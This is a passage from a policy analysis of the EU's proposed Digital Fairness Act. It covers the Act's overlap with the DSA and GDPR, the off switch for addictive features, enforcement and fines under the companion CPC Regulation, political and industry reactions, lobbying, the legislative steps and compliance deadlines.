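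One TikTok case shows that the DSA can also work quickly. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened a case, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and by August it had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. But the breach was easy to identify, because TikTok had launched the scheme without first submitting the required risk assessment. TikTok could also drop the rewards with little loss to its business, whereas its main app is built around endless scrolling.

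An off switch would be easy to check in the same way, because an inspector can open the app and look for it. That doesn't make Article 17 a better law than Article 35. The Commission's case on addictive design is taking years partly because the Commission wants much more than a switch.

Legislators could reasonably wait for a final decision on TikTok, which would clarify how far the DSA reaches, and then write the DFA to fit around it. But TikTok would almost certainly appeal, and EU courts often take years to decide such cases. Even a complete victory for the Commission would not help users of Netflix, mobile games or Replika.

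### One feature, several authorities

The industry has a stronger objection where the laws do overlap. If both proposals pass, endless scrolling on Instagram could come under the DSA, the DFA and the KIDS Act, and under the GDPR as well if the feed uses personal data. The AI Act would also apply to an AI companion inside the app. Data protection, consumer protection and market surveillance authorities might all be involved, alongside the Commission. CCIA calls this an "enforcement maze" and expects inconsistent decisions.

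Two laws can apply to the same feature without much trouble if a company can obey both. Several provisions of the DFA make that easier. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the DFA's ban on manipulative interfaces borrows the wording of Article 25 of the DSA, so a company that knows the DSA's standard largely knows the DFA's. The DFA's limits on personalised advertising exempt platforms already covered by the DSA's equivalent rules, and influencers on those platforms would use the labelling tool that the DSA already requires.

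The exception in Article 25 of the DSA for practices covered by the UCPD would also reduce overlap. The European Commission proposes that references to the UCPD in other laws should count as references to the DFA. If courts read the exception broadly, the DFA would then apply instead of Article 25 to most commercial practices, and companies would rarely face both bans on manipulation at once.

CCIA also warns that the DFA would conflict with the GDPR. It fears that the DFA's wider definition of vulnerable consumers would make companies monitor their users for signs of addiction or financial distress, while the GDPR requires them to collect as little data as possible. The articles on personalised advertising and prices address this concern by stating that traders need not process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. The general rule on vulnerability is less clear. But traders have been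 expected to foresee effects on vulnerable groups under the UCPD since 2005, and the maker of a companion app can foresee that some of its customers are lonely without reading anyone's messages. Article 17 doesn't raise this problem, because companies would offer the off switch to everybody.

Double fines are a more serious worry. The DSA and the Commission's new powers under the DFA each allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, so in theory one feature could cost a company 12%. But in *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice held that two authorities may punish the same conduct under different laws only if the rules are clear and predictable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalty is proportionate. These conditions protect companies against the worst outcome, but companies would still have to deal with two investigations.

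Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA contain no exception for consumer law, so on the largest platforms they would probably apply alongside Article 17 of the DFA. TikTok could obey both, for instance by adding an off switch and regular breaks in the feed. But Article 35 requires measures to be reasonable and proportionate, and TikTok could argue that Article 17 shows the EU's legislature considered an off switch enough for adults. The Commission would reply that the DFA sets a minimum for every trader, while the DSA requires more of the companies with the most users. Parliament and the Council could settle the point by stating in the DFA that an off switch doesn't limit what the Commission may require under the DSA.

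## Who would enforce the rules, and what happens next

A large video app might provide the off switch required by Article 17 of the DFA but put it four menus deep in every EU country, so that hardly anyone finds it and autoplay keeps running. If the final text requires a "very visible" control, as Virkkunen promised, the app would be breaking the law. National authorities or the Commission could then act, and the maximum fine would depend heavily on which of them did.

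### Proving the breach

Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the digital fairness chapter unfair in itself, so an inspector needs only a phone and a record of where the autoplay control is. A company could not defend itself by showing that most users would have left autoplay on anyway. It would probably argue instead that the control is easy to find, for example because the search box in its settings brings it up at once. Parliament and the Council could prevent much of this argument with a rule that is easy to check, such as requiring the control to be no more than one tap away from the video.

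The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 5(4)(c) also connects the new duties to the existing remedies for unfair practices. Since 2022 consumers have been able to claim compensation or a price reduction, or end the contract. Somebody who watched too much free video would struggle to prove a loss, so few people would sue this app individually. Consumer organisations have a better chance, because EU law on representative actions lets them ask a court to stop an unfair practice without proving that anyone lost money. That route should stay open, because that law's references to the UCPD would count as references to the DFA.

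### What national authorities can do

If a viewer in Lisbon complains, the Portuguese consumer authority could order the company to move the switch, at least for users in Portugal. If the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, Portuguese officials can ask the Irish authority for help under the current CPC Regulation. Authorities from several countries can also investigate together and negotiate changes with the company. If negotiations fail, each has to impose penalties under its own national law. The Commission helps coordinate these joint actions but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

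Consumer groups consider this system inadequate. Euroconsumers' *A Quantum Leap for European Consumer Enforcement* (2026) describes national responses to the same infringement as "fragmented, delayed, and contradictory" and cites a dispute over hand luggage as an example. In 2024 Spain fined five airlines a total of €179 million, partly for charging passengers extra for cabin bags, while travellers in most other countries went on paying. An app with a hidden switch could likewise draw a large fine in one country and no investigation in another.

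BEUC's *Modernising consumer protection enforcement in the EU* says authorities often have tight budgets and few staff, while online infringements can happen quickly and out of sight. Companies may profit for years before anyone responds. Businesses that obey the rules also lose out, which helps explain why BusinessEurope and the retail association EuroCommerce joined BEUC in 2025 in calling for reform.

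The proposed CPC Regulation would set timelines for key steps in cross-border cases and improve coordination of penalties, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). Non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU. This would matter most for small companion apps, whose makers may have no European office for authorities to contact.

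### When the Commission could take the case

Article 30(4) of the DFA would let the Commission investigate and enforce "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". In the current CPC Regulation, that term means an infringement that harms, or is likely to harm, consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states (18 countries), which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population (about 300 million people). If the new regulation keeps this definition, hiding a switch in all 27 countries would qualify, but hiding it only in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland would not, even though about two-thirds of the EU's population lives there.

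The Commission could take the case only because the DFA would be a regulation. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. The UCPD is a directive, so only 27 sets of national rules would bind the app, and the Commission would have no EU rule to enforce against it.

The EU could in theory let the Commission apply those national laws. The European Central Bank already does something similar when it supervises banks, under an EU regulation that requires it to apply national laws based on banking directives. The Commission's phrase "legal precondition" is therefore slightly too strong. Still, the DFA would give the Commission a single text to apply. Applying 27 versions of consumer law to one interface would be slow, and the company could challenge the Commission's reading of each.

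Its new powers would still leave gaps. The Consumer Rights Directive would remain a directive, so if the app also broke the rules on pre-contractual information, national authorities would presumably have to handle that breach.

The two proposed regulations divide the work between them.

| | Digital Fairness Act | New CPC Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The infringement | Off switch (Article 17), breach unfair in itself (Article 5(4)(c)) | |
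| Commission cases | Power to investigate and enforce (Article 30(4)) | Procedure (Chapter III) |
| Fines | Maximums (Article 35) | Coordination between countries |
| National authorities | | Timelines in cross-border cases |
| Companies from outside the EU | | Legal representative |

Accounts of the package differ on which law would contain the Commission's power to fine. The Commission's summary, which EUbusiness relays, lists fines of up to 6% of turnover under the CPC revision, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog places the figure in Article 35(6) of the DFA. Both are probably right, because the CPC Regulation would set the procedure for imposing fines and the DFA would set the maximum for breaches of its own rules.

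This division makes the laws depend on each other. If the DFA passed and the CPC Regulation stalled, Article 30(4) would refer to a chapter that didn't exist, and only national authorities could pursue the app. If the CPC Regulation passed first, the Commission would have a procedure but couldn't use it against a hidden off switch without the DFA.

### What a hidden switch could cost

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. For cross-border cases that national authorities handle under the CPC Regulation, each country would have to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million where turnover figures are unavailable.

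Suppose the app's owner has a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, including €20 billion in the member states concerned. The Commission could fine it up to €6 billion. National authorities could fine it up to €0.8 billion if national law capped fines at 4% of turnover in those member states, the lowest cap allowed. The Commission's maximum is seven and a half times as high, mainly because it includes turnover outside the EU. If all the company's turnover came from the member states concerned, the Commission's maximum would be only one and a half times as high.

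The difference could affect whether hiding the switch is profitable. If hiding it raised the company's revenue in those countries by 1%, the company would gain €200 million a year. It would take four years to gain €0.8 billion, the national maximum, and thirty years to gain €6 billion. National cases can easily last four years. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum, though, and a company will also consider the chance that nobody investigates.

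With centralised enforcement, a foreign government that wants to protect an app's owner can put pressure on the Commission, which also negotiates trade for the EU, instead of on 27 national authorities. Parliament and the Council could reduce this risk by letting national authorities take up a case if the Commission declined it or left it undecided for too long.

### Reactions since 11 November

The day before the proposal, BEUC published *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, in which it supported the DFA and called on Parliament and the Council to "stand firm" behind its objective. BEUC said little there about the strength of the remedy for addictive features, which has divided politicians more than any other part of the law.

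The Social Democrats in the European Parliament want addictive features to stay off until users give explicit consent, according to The Brussels Times. They also want non-personalised recommendations by default, although Article 17 probably doesn't cover recommender systems. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the group, accused the Commission of "hiding an 'off' switch in the settings". That is a little unfair, since Virkkunen wants the option to be very visible, but the app with four menus shows why Van Brempt is worried. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens said the Commission had chosen "to bow to the tech bros".

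The reaction of Liesbet Sommen, a Belgian Christian Democrat, may matter more because her party belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament. She praised the Commission's "courage in challenging systems that reward addiction", but asked why the safer design proposed for children couldn't apply to adults too. The Social Democrats and Greens hold only about 190 of the 720 seats. Even with the Left and the liberal Renew group, they would be about 50 votes short of a majority if everyone voted, so they would need support from the EPP or groups further to the right. Sommen spoke for herself, not the EPP, but her comments suggest that some of its members could be persuaded.

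Virkkunen defended the off switch as proportionate, partly because "it is part of companies' business plans to capture customers' attention". That explains why companies oppose stricter rules, but it is a poor reason not to impose them, since Article 17 exists because of such business plans.

Industry isn't united. CCIA, which represents technology companies, contrasted the DFA with the Commission's recent promise to cut red tape. Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe responded more mildly, asking legislators to focus on effective enforcement and genuine gaps in the law without burdening businesses that already comply. Retailers have much to gain from action against rivals that ignore the rules, and few depend on streaks or endless scrolling. They could support the new CPC Regulation while asking for fewer duties in the DFA.

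The German government, which objected in October to turning the UCPD into a regulation, cannot block the DFA alone. A blocking minority normally needs at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population, and Germany has just under a fifth.

The American government already opposed the EU's digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. That December, after the Commission fined X under the DSA, his trade representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, naming Spotify and SAP as possible targets. These threats concerned earlier laws, but fines based on worldwide turnover would give Washington a similar grievance. In the example above, €4.8 billion of the €6 billion maximum fine comes from turnover outside the member states concerned. The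 EU can reply that the same percentage applies to European companies, and that the DFA covers high-street shops as well as American platforms.

### Lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, and its German partner LobbyControl reported in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year to lobby the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the number of MEPs. Spending has apparently not fallen since. AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reported in June that the largest technology, energy and chemicals companies were spending more than ever.

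The October figures cover spending on every EU law that interests the industry, so they don't show how much companies spent on the DFA. They also come from companies' own entries in the EU's transparency register. Spending doesn't prove influence, either. The Commission rejected off-by-default settings after companies had lobbied it, but some evidence on autoplay supports its stated concern for consumers' experience.

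Lobbyists could weaken the rules considerably with small changes to the text that few people outside the negotiations would notice. The Commission's summary, as reported by EUbusiness, describes addictive features as those that encourage "excessive or compulsive spending", while Article 17 concerns use. If the narrower wording entered the law, the company behind a free video app could argue that its autoplay needs no switch because it costs viewers nothing.

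### Parliament and the Council

The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection will almost certainly lead Parliament's work on the proposal, because it handles consumer law. It held a first hearing on 26 January 2026, months before the European Commission published its text. An MEP called the rapporteur drafts the committee's amendments and negotiates them with representatives of the other political groups, including van Sparrentak. The committee then votes, and the full Parliament can confirm or change the committee's position.

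In the Council, national officials go through the text article by article before ministers take a position. These will probably be the competitiveness ministers, whose February meeting agenda included the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026). At least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population must agree. Lithuania takes over from Ireland as chair of most Council meetings in January 2027, so it will probably lead much of the early bargaining.

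Parliament and the Council then negotiate a common text, usually in closed meetings with the Commission. The new CPC Regulation is a separate proposal and has to go through the same steps. Negotiators could trade concessions between the two proposals, for example by accepting stronger powers for the Commission in return for fewer duties on companies.

A year before the proposal, the law firm Goodwin (2025) forecast that the DFA could enter into force by late 2027. The proposal arrived in the period Goodwin expected, but late 2027 still looks optimistic. The DSA took 23 months from proposal to entry into force, and the DFA would have about 13.

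### Twelve months to redesign

Under Article 40, the rules would apply 12 months after the DFA enters into force. If Goodwin's forecast is right, companies would have to provide off switches from late 2028. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls 12 months short for a law that requires redesign "across the entire B2C internet", meaning every online business that deals with consumers.

By comparison, the GDPR gave companies two years to comply and the DSA gave most platforms 15 months, although the largest had only four months after the Commission designated them. A year is therefore not unusual for a company such as TikTok, but the DFA would also apply to small shops and game studios, and Article 17 is only one of nearly twenty new obligations.

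A year is plenty of time to change autoplay. Netflix already has a control for it, and a service that can't add a button to its app on old televisions could stop autoplay on them from its servers. Replacing endless scrolling takes more work because the company has to build and test a feed with pages, but a large platform could do that in a few months.

Chatbots are harder to bring into compliance. Developers would first have to decide which behaviour counts as a simulated relationship, then change it without making the chatbot useless, and test it in long conversations in up to 24 official EU languages. Not knowing what the law requires is probably a bigger obstacle than engineering time. If the Commission published guidance in the eleventh month, many companies would have to redo their work.

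Companies will have more than 12 months' notice, because Parliament and the Council usually agree on a text well before it enters into force. For the DSA, the gap was almost seven months. A large platform will have no good excuse for waiting until entry into force to start preparing, but a small studio may not follow negotiations in Brussels. Parliament and the Council could keep the 12 months for autoplay and other features that are simple to disable, and start the period for simulated relationships only once the Commission has published guidance.
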